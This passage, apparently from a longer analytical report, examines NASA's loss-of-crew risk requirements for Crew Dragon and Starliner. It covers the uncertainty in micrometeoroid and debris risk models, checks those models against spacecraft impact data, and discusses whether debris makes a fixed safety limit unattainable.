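The Demo-2 figure of 1 in 276 is hard to reconcile with the contract. According to the contracting officer, SpaceX had to reach 1 in 270 without credit for mitigations, and NASA recorded in March 2020 that SpaceX had met its contract requirement. If Crew Dragon had already reached 1 in 270 by itself, inspections should have lowered the risk well below 1 in 276, which is only about 2 per cent lower than 1 in 270. When NASA divided the requirement in 2015, it planned for its own measures to remove about a quarter of the total risk.

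The most plausible explanation is that the contractor's result was measured against the limit of 1 in 200 for the vehicle alone, and the Demo-2 figure against the limit of 1 in 270 for the mission with mitigations. Lueders's reference to "SpaceX and the operational controls" fits this division. If NASA's measures removed the planned share of the risk, Crew Dragon alone would have had an LOC probability of about 1 in 204, which would have met the contractors' limit of 1 in 200 but not the limit of 1 in 270. NASA has not confirmed this value, which depends entirely on the assumption about the mitigations.

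The explanation works only if NASA was holding SpaceX to 1 in 200 by March 2020, although in 2018 the contracting officer still gave the requirement as 1 in 270. NASA could have amended the contract. Earlier changes to the requirements had added about $91 million to SpaceX's development work and $191 million to Boeing's by April 2018, but GAO does not list an amendment to the LOC clause. Alternatively, the March calculation may have used more favourable inputs than the one in May. In either case, the public figures support the claim that Crew Dragon met 1 in 270 with inspections, but don't show that it would have done so without them.

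### Whether the figure covers 210 days

Demo-2 was also much shorter than the 210-day mission to which the limit of 1 in 270 applies. NASA planned for the two astronauts to spend one to four months at the station. The length matters because the MMOD risk grows with each day in orbit.

This example assumes that MMOD makes up half of the risk in the 1 in 276 figure. If NASA calculated that figure for a four-month flight, the same capsule would have an LOC probability of about 1 in 201 over 210 days and would miss the requirement. If NASA calculated it for 210 days, the LOC probability for a four-month flight would be about 1 in 351.

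Finch presented 1 in 276 as the probability for the Demo-2 flight, which suggests that the figure covers the shorter stay. Lueders, however, said that the vehicle and the mitigations met the requirement, which the programme defines for 210 days. The two statements are hard to reconcile if the figure covers only four months. The risk would already have been 0.362 per cent after 120 days, leaving 0.008 percentage points of the permitted risk for the other 90 days. If MMOD risk accumulated at that rate throughout a 210-day mission, it would account for about 5 per cent of the total. But the panel had reported in January 2018 that MMOD was the largest contributor for both capsules, and shielding and inspection are unlikely to have reduced it that far.

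If Lueders meant the requirement as written, 1 in 276 is probably the value for 210 days. Steve Jurczyk, the NASA associate administrator who chaired the readiness review, gave some support to this reading when he said that the review had checked Crew Dragon against the certification requirements for Demo-2 and that the results would carry over to later missions, including the first regular crew rotation. Some doubt remains because analysts may have assigned a first crewed flight additional risks that later flights would not have, which could make the total risk of a short test flight similar to that of a longer routine mission.

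### Meeting, changing, waiving and accepting

A vehicle meets a limit when its risk, calculated under the prescribed rules, is no higher than the limit. NASA can also change the limit or its rules, which alters the test for every later vehicle. A waiver leaves the limit in force but excuses a particular vehicle or mission from it. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by an authorised official to proceed with a known remaining risk. A waiver always involves accepting risk, but officials must also accept risk when a vehicle meets every limit, because some danger remains.

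NASA changed the rule in March 2015, when it introduced the contractors' share of 1 in 200.

In May 2017, McErlean said that NASA would probably have to deal with the shortfall through a "risk acceptance waiver". He wanted a formal decision that set out the alternatives and consequences in full and was signed by the appropriate authorities. In its 2018 reply to GAO, NASA said that the programme would request a waiver if a contractor's system could not meet 1 in 270. NASA later declared that both companies met their requirements, so it did not need to waive the limit for the whole mission.

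The outcome for ascent and entry is less clear. The panel had expected both companies to miss the limit of 1 in 500, but the figures NASA released for Demo-2 cover only the mission as a whole. A capsule with a total risk of 1 in 276 could still have exceeded 1 in 500 for those two phases. SpaceX's new parachutes may have reduced the risk enough to meet the limit, or NASA may have granted a waiver. The public statements from May 2020 do not show which happened.

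NASA formally accepted risk before Demo-2. Jurczyk told reporters that "reviewing and accepting the risks" was a big part of a flight readiness review, and his board voted unanimously to proceed. The board had spent a long time on the new parachutes, which had gone through fewer tests than NASA would normally expect. It also considered a fire-suppression system under the capsule's floor that had performed below expectations in a test, and judged the risk to be very low. NASA certified Crew Dragon for regular crew flights in November 2020.

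### How the panel wanted NASA to accept risk

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel worried that the agency could accept too much risk through a series of small decisions. An extract in SpaceRef's *NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Annual Report 2015* (2016) describes a "continuing and unacknowledged accretion of risk" across NASA's spaceflight programmes. Managers seemed to recognise each increase as they accepted it, but the panel was not convinced they recognised the combined effect.

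Small increases in risk can add up. A vehicle at exactly 1 in 270 has a risk of 0.37 per cent. If a manager accepts a change that adds 0.02 percentage points, the risk rises to 1 in 256, which can look negligible. After five such changes, it is 1 in 213. Analysts can use a limit on total risk to catch this drift, but only if they recalculate the total after each change and officials agree on the method.

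Schedule pressure could also influence these decisions. NASA had bought Soyuz seats only until late 2019, and GAO reported that contracting for and building more usually took three years. A long delay to both capsules could therefore have left the station without an American crew. The panel noted that NASA had funded two companies partly to avoid accepting undesired risk to keep the station staffed. The panel saw no evidence that the programme's leaders were putting the schedule ahead of safety. But it expected several certification issues to need high-level decisions on accepting risk within the next year, and it thought the quickest options might sometimes mean accepting more risk.

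GAO was concerned that in early 2018 the same official managed safety for the Commercial Crew Program and served as its independent safety authority. He would have had to endorse the programme's certification recommendation in both roles. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia had recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle programme, partly because combining roles had made responsibilities unclear. NASA's safety chief told GAO that the arrangement involved an inherent conflict, though he had great confidence in the official. In July 2018 NASA approved a policy that separated the two roles, and different people now hold them.

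### Starliner's certification and the missing lessons

Meeting the LOC requirement is only one condition for certification. Starliner is still not certified, seven years after the programme documented that Boeing had met the requirement. On 30 June 2026, NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) wrote in *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* that certification was unlikely before 2027. Starliner's next flight will carry cargo instead of astronauts so that NASA can check the changes made since the troubled crewed test flight of 2024. The helium leaks and propulsion failures remained unresolved in March 2026, according to the audit as quoted in *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026). By then, Crew Dragon had completed 12 crewed missions.

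In February 2026, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said Starliner would not carry another crew until engineers understood and corrected the technical causes of the failures, NASA fully qualified the propulsion system, and the investigation's recommendations were in place (Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026)). He did not mention a new LOC value.

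The delay has also held up NASA's account of what it learned from using LOC as a safety threshold. In 2018, GAO recommended that NASA document these lessons for future crewed missions after completing the certification review. NASA agreed and expected to finish by the end of May 2019. In August 2025, officials told GAO that they would document the lessons after Boeing's review, which they then planned for the first quarter of 2026. GAO's latest status page lists the recommendation as open. If NASA waits for Starliner's certification, it will document the lessons at least seven and a half years later than planned, about three years before the station's planned retirement in 2030.

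## How far the estimates can be trusted

A loss-of-crew (LOC) estimate can be wrong because its inputs are uncertain, the model makes a false assumption, or analysts left out an accident that later happens. Analysts can express input uncertainty as a range around the estimate and look for model errors by comparing predictions with damage to real spacecraft. An omitted accident is harder to find before it happens or nearly happens.

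### The range around 1 in 300

In 2017 a member of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel gave an example of the uncertainty in these estimates. One calculation at the time put the overall risk at 1 in 300, but statistically the value could be anywhere from 1 in 140 to 1 in 1,200, according to minutes that Bergin quotes. The highest risk in that range is almost nine times the lowest.

NASA's limits for a whole station mission (1 in 150, 1 in 200 and 1 in 270) all fall inside that range. The range also includes the 1 in 500 limit for ascent and entry alone, and Constellation's abandoned goal of 1 in 1,000. A capsule with this estimate could be more than four times as safe as the 1 in 270 requirement, or dangerous enough to breach NASA's 1 in 150 threshold.

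If the range covers the middle 90 per cent of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, the mean risk is about 1 in 330. The capsule then passes NASA's test, which uses the mean. But there is about a 26 per cent chance that the true risk is worse than 1 in 270, and a 6 per cent chance that it is worse than 1 in 150.

Crew Dragon's figure for its first crewed flight, 1 in 276, was only about 2 per cent inside the limit. If its range was anything like the one in the panel's example, the calculation could not show whether the capsule narrowly met or narrowly missed the limit.

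The estimate is more useful for comparing designs than for checking one against a fixed limit. If the debris model overstates the flux by half, it overstates the debris risk of a thin shield and a thick one by roughly the same proportion, so the thick shield still has the lower estimated risk. But the same error can push a capsule's estimated risk over a fixed limit. The panel's minutes from 2017 draw a similar distinction, stating that judging a system's safety by the absolute number is "probably a misuse of the LOC estimate". Minutes from 2015, which Bergin also quotes, call LOC "a theoretical number".

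The panel praised NASA and the companies for using the analysis to make the capsules safer, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Reiterates Need for Constancy of Purpose*. But the panel left NASA to decide whether "the risk portrayed by the analysis, with its large uncertainties, is acceptable".

### Assumptions that a range can miss

More data can reduce the statistical part of the uncertainty. According to the National Research Council's *Limiting Future Collision Risk to Spacecraft* (2011), years of observations by NASA's main debris radar had almost eliminated the statistical uncertainty by 2001 for the smaller, more hazardous sizes of debris that the radar can detect.

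The radar measures how strongly a fragment reflects its beam, and analysts infer the fragment's size from that. They assume that test samples on the ground have the same mix of shapes and materials as debris in orbit. They describe each fragment by a single length, and for damage calculations they treat it as an aluminium sphere of that diameter.

The choice of sphere to represent a debris fragment can make the estimated risk too high or too low. The National Research Council cites one study in which the usual assumptions led to shields stronger than necessary. In another study, matching the sphere to the fragment's mass instead would have made the shields too weak. Nobody can assign a probability to such an assumption being right, so the usual error bars don't include this uncertainty. The Council suggested that analysts vary each assumption within reasonable bounds and report how much the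 risk changes.

The Council's committee asked NASA for an uncertainty analysis but did not receive one. It also did not receive a comparison of the models' predictions with measurements. It found that the debris and meteoroid programmes dealt well with uncertainty when it was either negligible or obvious. In 1987, for example, specialists told NASA headquarters that nobody had measured debris in the sizes that mattered for the planned space station, and the briefing led to the radar programme. In 1993 NASA delayed a shuttle launch because of doubts about the damage a predicted meteor storm could do. An error of a factor of two or three is harder to notice, but it is large enough to determine whether a capsule meets its limit.

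NASA has since published several comparisons with real spacecraft. They test different parts of the calculation, but none directly tests the risk of a fatal impact on a crew capsule.

### Predicted and actual satellite failures

A team from the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, the agency's in-house group for independent technical reviews, compared predicted failures with the histories of working satellites. Squire's *Evaluating Micrometeoroid and Orbital Debris Risk Assessments Using Anomaly Data* reports the results for 73 spacecraft of three designs. The team considered only pressurised tanks and batteries because impact failures there are relatively easy to recognise, as when a punctured tank ruptures.

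Using BUMPER, NASA's impact-risk code, the team calculated that 11.3 of these parts should have failed since launch. The operators had reported two failures, one in a tank and one in a battery cell. If the prediction and the reports were both right, the probability of so few failures would be about 0.1 per cent.

The team then varied some of the uncertain details. Two sources disagreed about the thickness of one tank's wall, and neither seemed more credible. Another tank held fuel only for the climb to orbit, and the operator later let the remaining fuel freeze, so an impact might not have ruptured it or might have gone unnoticed. The team left that tank out of its main analysis. The team also considered whether something other than a particle had caused the battery failure.

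| Assumption | Failures predicted | Failures reported | Probability of so few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 11.3 | 2 | 0.096% |
| One tank's wall is 1.5 mm thick, not 1.0 mm | 8.2 | 2 | 1.15% |
| Launch-fuel tank included, with the thickest reported wall | 12.8 | 2 | 0.03% |
| Launch-fuel tank included, with the thinnest reported wall | 18.6 | 2 | 0.0002% |
| Battery failure had another cause | 11.3 | 1 | 0.015% |

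Half a millimetre of metal reduced the number of predicted failures by more than a quarter, but the prediction still exceeded the number of reported failures in every case.

The main analysis predicted between five and six times as many failures as the two that operators reported, but two is too few to estimate that ratio precisely. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, two observed failures are compatible with an expected number from about 0.2 to 7.2. The overprediction could therefore be as small as 1.6 times or as large as nearly 50, even if operators reported every failure.

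The team may well have missed some failures caused by impacts. Squire writes that many commercial operators would rather return a satellite to service than spend money finding out why it failed, and that some are reluctant to share their records. In their predictions, analysts often assume the worst about which damage disables a part. They also use damage equations from tests of crewed vehicles, whose walls differ from those of satellites. The mismatch between predicted and observed failures varied widely between parts, although the team used the same debris model for all of them, so an error in that model alone is unlikely to explain it.

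One operator also supplied records of six small, unexplained changes in its satellites' motion, which it attributed to impacts. The team estimated each particle's size from the push it gave the satellite, but material thrown back from the crater adds an uncertain amount to that push. Depending on the amount assumed, the debris model predicted 24, 70 or 164 such impacts, compared with the six recorded. The predictions came closer to the observations when the team modeled the particles as eight-sided or crumpled shapes instead of solid spheres.

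Of the three comparisons, this one comes closest to testing dangerous impacts, because it counts failed parts and includes particles several millimetres across. It suggests that NASA's method overstates the risk. But Squire warns against applying the probabilities to other spacecraft, and the impact records provide little evidence about particles outside a range of roughly 3 to 5 millimetres. The satellites were also in different orbits, where debris hit them at about 14 kilometres per second on average, compared with about 10 near the station. For these reasons, a capsule's estimated risk can't be corrected just by dividing it by five or six.

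### Craters on returned Dragon capsules

NASA has also checked the predictions on SpaceX's first Dragon, the cargo capsule that preceded Crew Dragon. Hyde, Christiansen and colleagues, in *SpaceX Dragon Spacecraft Post Flight MMOD Inspection Campaign*, examined the capsules from 20 station flights between 2012 and 2020. Inspectors shone a flashlight along the surface at a low angle, marked suspicious pits, and studied them under a microscope. They then compared the pits with prelaunch photographs to rule out tool marks and handling damage.

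The team recorded 315 impact features. In test shots at the two main heat-protection materials, particles left marks about 10 or 11 times as wide as themselves, so the team could estimate particle sizes from the marks in those materials. It then used BUMPER 3 and the current debris and meteoroid models to predict how many particles of each size should have hit the inspected areas. The predictions generally matched the observations well.

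This is good evidence for the models' predictions of small particles in the station's orbit. But the largest particle size estimated was only 0.45 millimetres, for a piece of steel that left a crater 4.8 millimetres wide and 1.4 millimetres deep in the side of a capsule that flew in the winter of 2017–18. The modelled flux falls steeply above one millimetre, so a good match below half a millimetre does not show that the models are right about larger particles.

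The inspected areas were also too small to reveal many rare impacts. Each area multiplied by its time at the station, summed over all 20 flights, comes to about 29 square metre-years. The satellite study covered nearly a hundred times as much. A hypothetical crew capsule with 20 square metres of vulnerable surface would accumulate 11.5 square metre-years in a 210-day mission, so the whole Dragon campaign is equivalent to about two and a half of these missions.

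If debris had a 0.2 per cent chance of fatally damaging that capsule per mission, inspectors would expect only 0.005 hits of that severity on an equally vulnerable surface in the entire campaign. If the true risk were ten times higher, they would still have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding such a hit, so the inspections could have missed an error that large in the estimated risk of fatal impacts.

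The team could also regularly examine only part of the edge of the main heat shield, the surface that matters most on re-entry. The trunk covered most of the shield in orbit. The team concentrated on the less heated side of the capsule because charring made impacts on the hotter side very difficult to find. The less heated side faced forward at the station and received more debris.

Chemical analysis could improve the size estimates, because a dense particle does more damage than a light one of the same size. The team had analysed only 6 of its 40 core samples when it published. Inspectors have collected data from most flights of the second-generation Dragon, which includes the crew version, and Hyde and colleagues plan to report the results later. Crewed flights last about half a year, so each can add more exposure than a month-long cargo flight.

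### Meteoroid counts from Pegasus and LDEF

The satellite study and the Dragon inspections did not separate natural particles from debris. Moorhead and colleagues tested NASA's meteoroid model, MEM 3, using spacecraft for which they could at least roughly separate the two.

NASA launched three Pegasus satellites in 1965, when there was so little debris in orbit that Moorhead and colleagues could attribute all the impacts to meteoroids. Each satellite carried large panels that produced an electrical discharge when a particle pierced their aluminium skin. The researchers compared MEM 3's predictions with data from Pegasus II and III. The thickest panels on those two satellites, with 0.4 millimetres of aluminium, recorded 201 penetrations by the end of 1965, and MEM 3 predicted only a third to a half as many.

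The Long Duration Exposure Facility (LDEF), a satellite covered with test surfaces, spent nearly six years in orbit before NASA retrieved it. Moorhead and colleagues compared the model with existing counts of craters at least a millimetre wide on three of the satellite's sides. They estimated how many of those craters came from debris using particle residues from a separate LDEF experiment. This time the model predicted about twice as many craters as had been counted on two of the three sides. One of these was the side facing away from the Earth, where debris had probably made few of the craters, so a wrong estimate of its share could not explain the excess there.

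The opposite errors mean that no single correction to the flux would fix both predictions. One likely cause of the errors is the damage equations, which come mostly from tests with metal projectiles. No gun tests have used material like that of a meteoroid. The model's lower size limit also matters because it excludes very light particles that could still pierce a Pegasus panel. When the team extended the model to include them, one damage equation predicted more penetrations than Pegasus had recorded. Electrical faults could also have triggered some of the Pegasus detectors.

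Moorhead and colleagues consider the results consistent with an uncertainty of about a factor of three in the meteoroid flux. Meteoroids account for 27 per cent of the expected penetrations in the station calculation described earlier, so the total would rise by 54 per cent if the true meteoroid flux were three times the modelled one, and fall by 18 per cent if it were a third.

Both satellites measured particles near the small end of the dangerous range. Moorhead and colleagues note that a spacecraft's outer skin is typically about a millimetre thick, so the Pegasus panels responded to meteoroids somewhat smaller than those that usually threaten a spacecraft. As with Dragon, engineers have to extrapolate from common small impacts to rare large ones. The team concluded that only new measurements in space of particles in the dangerous range are likely to settle the question.

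### The first shuttle flight in retrospect

More accurate particle counts would not correct an estimate that omits a possible accident. The shuttle's early estimates show how large the resulting error can be. In 2017 Bill Gerstenmaier, who then led NASA's human spaceflight programmes, recalled that engineers had put the risk to the crew of the first flight, in 1981, at between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000. According to Spaceflight Now, NASA later used data from shuttle flights to recalculate that risk as 1 in 12, roughly 40 to 400 times the earlier estimates.

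The flight succeeded, but that was weak evidence for the original figures, because a crew would have a 92 per cent chance of surviving even if the risk of loss were 1 in 12.

The figure of 1 in 12 is also an estimate, and the revision probably reflects several errors in the earlier one. Analysts may have left out some accidents and set the probabilities of others too low. Gerstenmaier did not separate these two errors in his reported remarks. They can be hard to tell apart, because a list that includes "heat shield failure" may still omit the particular way a heat shield fails.

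After the first shuttle flights and before the Challenger disaster in 1986, NASA still officially put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found estimates ranging from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher risks, and management gave the lowest. The shuttle's final record of one loss in about 68 flights was closest to the engineers' estimates.

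These early errors do not show that today's estimates are wrong by a factor of 40. The National Research Council writes that NASA's managers before Challenger did not encourage probabilistic risk assessment or seem to understand it, whereas the capsule programme made it a requirement. Modern analysts can also learn from the shuttle's history, but their estimates can include only accidents they have thought of. Before Crew Dragon's first crewed flight, Kathy Lueders, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, said that the teams had worked hard to reduce the risks "we know of" and would keep looking for others.

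### Starliner's thruster failures

NASA documented in August 2019 that Starliner met its loss-of-crew requirement. That December, on its first uncrewed flight, the capsule had two software coding errors and unexpectedly lost communication with the ground, according to NASA. The first flight with astronauts, in June 2024, had worse problems.

As Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams approached the station in Starliner, five of the service module's thrusters failed. The capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement and could no longer move forward to dock. It docked after controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters. NASA later brought Starliner home without a crew. During the return, a thruster on the crew module failed, leaving only one other to control the capsule in the same direction. If a crew had been aboard, losing that last thruster "would have resulted in a loss of crew",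 according to the investigation report quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*.

On 19 February 2026 NASA classified Starliner's Crew Flight Test as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the loss of manoeuvrability and the financial damage. The category covers losses of at least $2 million, the loss of a crewed vehicle and unexpected departures from controlled flight. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said the cost was about 100 times the $2 million threshold. He added that the classification did not mean the flight was comparable to the Challenger and Columbia disasters, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). NASA also gave the Type A classification to a research aircraft's wheels-up landing in which nobody was hurt, so the classification does not provide a new LOC value.

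The investigation report gives stronger reasons to doubt the 2019 result. Some of the danger came from a known thruster problem. Tests before the first uncrewed flight had shown that the thrusters could get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for, and thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA still accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heating problem. Investigations of the earlier failures had often stopped at the immediate cause or left the problem unexplained, and NASASpaceflight (2026) quotes the finding that some diagnoses were wrong.

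Thruster failure is an obvious item for a risk assessment, so analysts may well have included it in 2019, but they could still have underestimated the chance of several thrusters failing together. If each of five thrusters has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during an approach, and the failures are independent, all five fail on 1 approach in a quadrillion. If excess heat disables all five together on 1 approach in 1,000, that shared cause accounts for practically all the risk of losing all five.

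Another flaw is a better example of a missing scenario. NASA required Starliner to be able to leave orbit even after two failures in its propulsion system. According to SpaceQ (2026), the design had lacked this protection since early development, but the problem was discovered only shortly before the crewed launch. If the 2019 calculation was based on the capsule having the required protection, it understated the risk. Suppose again that each failure has an independent chance of 1 in 100. The chance of losing the system on a mission is then 1 in 10,000 if it can survive only one failure, compared with one in a million if it can survive two.

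Starliner lost control on its first crewed flight, a near miss that makes the estimated 1 in 270 risk of losing the crew harder to believe but does not rule it out. Even if all of that risk came from losses of control, and only one in ten of those killed the crew, the capsule would lose control on only about 4 per cent of its flights. Isaacman judged that the vehicle, without proper qualification, was less reliable for crew survival than other crewed spacecraft.

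### The largest item in the estimate and the largest danger

In 2018 the safety panel ranked MMOD and the parachutes as the top risks for both vehicles, but Starliner's most serious trouble so far came from its thrusters. The ranking may still have correctly reflected the calculated risks.

MMOD is prominent in such a ranking partly because analysts know how to calculate its risk. They have a model of the particles, a formula for the damage and a known length of stay, so every capsule's estimate includes a substantial MMOD risk. But a hidden design flaw adds nothing to the estimate until someone finds it. Cautious assumptions about damage can raise MMOD's share further, as the satellite study suggests.

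The hypothetical capsule from the discussion of inspections has an estimated risk of 0.30 per cent from MMOD and 0.20 per cent from everything else, so MMOD makes up 60 per cent of the total. If the MMOD estimate is six times too high and the other is three times too low, the true risks are 0.05 and 0.60 per cent. The true total is then 0.65 per cent, higher than the estimated 0.50, but MMOD makes up only 8 per cent of it. Engineers who followed the original ranking would add shielding when they could save more lives by looking for flaws elsewhere.

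The errors could also go the other way. Starliner's failures did not reduce the number of particles that hit Crew Dragon. A capsule with reliable thrusters and parachutes has little other risk, so a rise in debris or an overlooked weak spot in its heat shield could make MMOD the largest danger in fact as well as in the calculation.

No crew has died from a debris or meteoroid impact. The four spacecraft accidents that killed crews in flight had other causes: a parachute failure on Soyuz 1 in 1967, a valve that opened too early on Soyuz 11 in 1971, a leaking booster joint on Challenger, and foam from Columbia's fuel tank.

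This record is compatible with a serious MMOD risk. The shuttle's 2009 assessment put the chance of a fatal impact at 1 in 277 per flight. If that figure had applied to all 135 flights, the chance of no fatal impact would still have been 61 per cent. Crew Dragon's record is much shorter. At a hypothetical MMOD risk of 1 in 600 per mission, its first 12 crewed missions would have had a 98 per cent chance of avoiding a fatal impact. At ten times that risk, the chance would still have been 82 per cent.

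## Whether debris risk is irreducible and makes a fixed limit unattainable

Nobody can clear the particles out of a capsule's orbit, so it is tempting to call the debris risk irreducible and to conclude that no vehicle may be able to meet a fixed limit on total risk. But people can call a risk irreducible for several reasons:

- The designer does not control the flux.
- Further reduction would cost too much mass or money.
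- No single operator can reduce the risk alone.
- A hit remains a matter of chance, however well analysts understand the environment.

Each of these is at least partly true of debris, but a capsule can still meet a limit of 1 in 270 if the remaining risk is small enough.

### Which meanings apply to debris

The risk depends partly on how many particles cross the orbit, which designers cannot change. It also depends on the capsule's vulnerable area, the size of particle its shields can stop, the length of its stay and whether anyone finds the damage in time. Engineers and mission planners have some control over these last four factors.

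Mission length alone can determine whether a vehicle meets the limit. The hypothetical capsule from the discussion of inspections has a 0.30 per cent risk from MMOD over 210 days and 0.20 per cent from everything else, or 1 in 200 in total. On a 14-day mission in the same environment, its MMOD risk is 0.02 per cent and its total risk 0.22 per cent, about 1 in 455. It therefore misses the 1 in 270 limit on the long mission but easily meets it on the short one. Although the environment affects the risk per day, NASA chooses how many days the mission lasts. Phil McAlister, then NASA's director of human spaceflight development, called exposure time "one of the most significant drivers to risk", as quoted in *Safety in the New Exploration Age* (Werner and Zak, 2015).

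Planners can sometimes also control the flux through their choice of orbit. Lausson (2026), in *Le « sweet spot » à 425 km*, reports that NASA chose an altitude of about 425 kilometres for Artemis III, a crewed test flight in Earth orbit planned for 2027, to limit the crew's exposure to radiation and to debris from large satellite constellations. Planners don't have this choice for a capsule going to a space station, because it must fly to the station's orbit.

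Whether to add more protection depends on a judgement about what the extra safety is worth, and the answer can differ between an existing rocket stage and a new one that will carry people. Before the first test flight of Orion, NASA's capsule for deep space, in 2014, engineers considered adding protective material to the rocket's upper stage. Werner and Zak report that the engineers decided the risk did not justify a design change for that uncrewed flight, and reduced it by shortening the time in low orbit. For crewed flights, NASA was then planning a new upper stage with impact protection designed in from the start.

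In 2017, a member of the safety panel said he knew of no cheap improvements left for the station capsules. That suggests further reductions in risk had become expensive, but it does not show that they were impossible, and the estimates improved over the next three years.

Engineers cannot guarantee a capsule's safety, because even if they knew the exact flux, they could not predict whether a particle would hit it. But they can lower the probability of a fatal hit, since halving the vulnerable area halves the expected number. Engineers routinely make engines safer even though engine failures also involve chance.

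Some of the danger is also predictable. Wood (2026) reports in *Could meteor storms harm NASA's future moon missions?* that if forecasters expected a major meteor outburst, NASA would delay the mission or keep the crew inside until it passed.

### The Russian test of November 2021

No single operator can control the debris environment. On 15 November 2021, a year after NASA certified Crew Dragon, Russia destroyed its satellite Cosmos 1408 with a missile. The people aboard the station sheltered in their docked capsules, including a Crew Dragon that had arrived days earlier.

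The test added fragments to the environment without changing the capsule. Even a small increase in flux could have pushed the estimated risk past the limit of 1 in 270, because NASA's 2020 estimate was already 1 in 276. If MMOD made up half of that estimate, and debris accounted for 73 per cent of the MMOD risk, as it did in the calculation for the station, a rise of about 6 per cent in dangerous debris would have been enough to exceed the limit.

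NASA could not have prevented the test and could only respond afterwards, for example by inspecting the capsule more often or shortening its stay. But Russia could have prevented it, so the added risk was avoidable, though not by NASA.

Governments can reduce the debris risk together. In 2007 the United Nations endorsed nonbinding guidelines under which operators should prevent explosions, avoid deliberately destroying satellites and remove spent vehicles from crowded orbits. In December 2022 the General Assembly passed a nonbinding resolution calling on states not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests with ground-launched missiles.

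Debris-removal projects target dead satellites and rocket stages. Nobody has a practical way to collect millions of millimetre-sized fragments, but removing a large object prevents it from breaking up into more of them. At the station's altitude, the thin atmosphere drags small fragments down fairly quickly, so the flux there depends heavily on new breakups and on debris descending from higher orbits. Preventing breakups can therefore help sooner there than at altitudes where fragments stay in orbit for decades.

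Even if governments halved the debris flux, the hypothetical capsule would still exceed the limit of 1 in 270. Its MMOD risk would fall from 0.30 to about 0.19 per cent, because the meteoroids would remain, and its total risk would be about 1 in 256. To meet the limit without any other change, the debris flux would have to fall by about 59 per cent, and nobody building a capsule to launch in a few years can count on that.

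### The argument that no design can pass

The claim that debris makes a fixed limit unattainable can be set out in four steps:

1. The limit covers the total risk to the crew.
2. The environment sets part of that risk.
3. After every feasible measure, that part leaves too little room for the other risks.
4. Therefore no feasible design meets the limit.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on step 3. A limit of 1 in 10 would also cover the total risk, and the environment would also set part of that risk, but a capsule could easily meet the limit. Debris therefore makes a limit unattainable only if the smallest MMOD risk engineers can achieve, added to the smallest risk they can achieve from everything else, exceeds that limit.

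The answer also depends on which measures count as feasible. If better shielding halved the hypothetical capsule's critical hits, its MMOD risk would fall to 0.15 per cent and its total risk to 1 in 286, which meets the limit without any inspection. If the rocket could not lift the extra shielding, NASA could still bring the capsule within the limit by counting inspections or shortening the stay. Anyone who claims that no design can meet the limit has to rule out every feasible combination of these measures.

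Constellation's managers in effect judged step 3 true for their goal of 1 in 1,000. The safety panel's minutes describe that goal as impossible and connect this with MMOD. But the history gives less support to the idea that debris alone was responsible. Werner and Zak attribute the retreat to the dangers of explosive propellant and re-entry as well as debris. They also cite Tommaso Sgobba, a former head of the European Space Agency's flight safety office, who argued that engineers would have made rockets more reliable by now if they knew how.

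The limits that NASA later set for Orion and its rocket, the Space Launch System, point the same way. During launch and ascent, Orion could contribute a risk of at most 1 in 1,400 and the rocket 1 in 550. The limit for entry, descent and landing was 1 in 650. If each used its full allowance, the sum would be

0.071% + 0.182% + 0.154% = 0.407%, or about 1 in 246

That is four times the risk allowed by a goal of 1 in 1,000, before counting any time in orbit, and it also exceeds 1 in 270. These figures are upper limits, and the vehicles may do better, but they suggest that in 2015 NASA did not expect rockets and heat shields to be safe enough to meet 1 in 1,000, even if there were no debris in orbit.

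The evidence for step 3 is much weaker at 1 in 270. According to Werner and Zak, nobody was sure in 2015 that the capsules could meet that limit. McAlister believed in-flight measures would close the gap but said NASA had not yet defined how. By May 2020 NASA had calculated a risk of 1 in 276 for Crew Dragon, counting inspections. If that calculation is right, step 3 is false at 1 in 270 when operations count. The public figures don't show whether any capsule could have met 1 in 270 through design alone.

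The margin was too small and the uncertainty too large to prove that Crew Dragon's true risk is below the limit, but this does not establish step 3 either. The estimates that failed to meet the limit for years reflect how safe analysts thought two designs were at particular dates, while both designs were still changing.

### What NASA can do when a vehicle misses the limit

There are six main ways to respond when no available design meets a limit. The table applies them to the hypothetical capsule, whose calculated risk is 1 in 200 on a 210-day mission.

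| Response | Risk compared with the limit | Calculated risk to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Relax the limit to 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Limit only the risk that the design causes | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 |
| Count inspection and rescue that remove 43 per cent of the MMOD risk | 1 in 270 | 1 in 270 |
| Shorten the mission to 119 days | 1 in 270 | 1 in 270 |
| Accept an exception | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
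| Do not fly | None | None from this capsule |

NASA relaxed its loss-of-crew limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 270. Relaxing a limit can make it useful again, because designers may give up on a target they consider impossible. But if NASA relaxes the limit each time a vehicle misses it, the limit no longer constrains designers.

A limit that covered only design-caused risk and left out debris entirely would remove a reason to add shielding, although it seems fair to a company that cannot control the debris flux. Both companies had added shielding partly to improve their loss-of-crew (LOC) values. The contractors' limit of 1 in 200 keeps this incentive because it counts MMOD damage and excludes only NASA's own measures in flight.

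NASA could also judge a design against a fixed debris model, as the contracting officer said Boeing's contract did. The company then has a stable target, and debris from a later weapons test cannot put an acceptable design in breach of contract. But NASA still needs a separate, current estimate to judge the danger to the crew.

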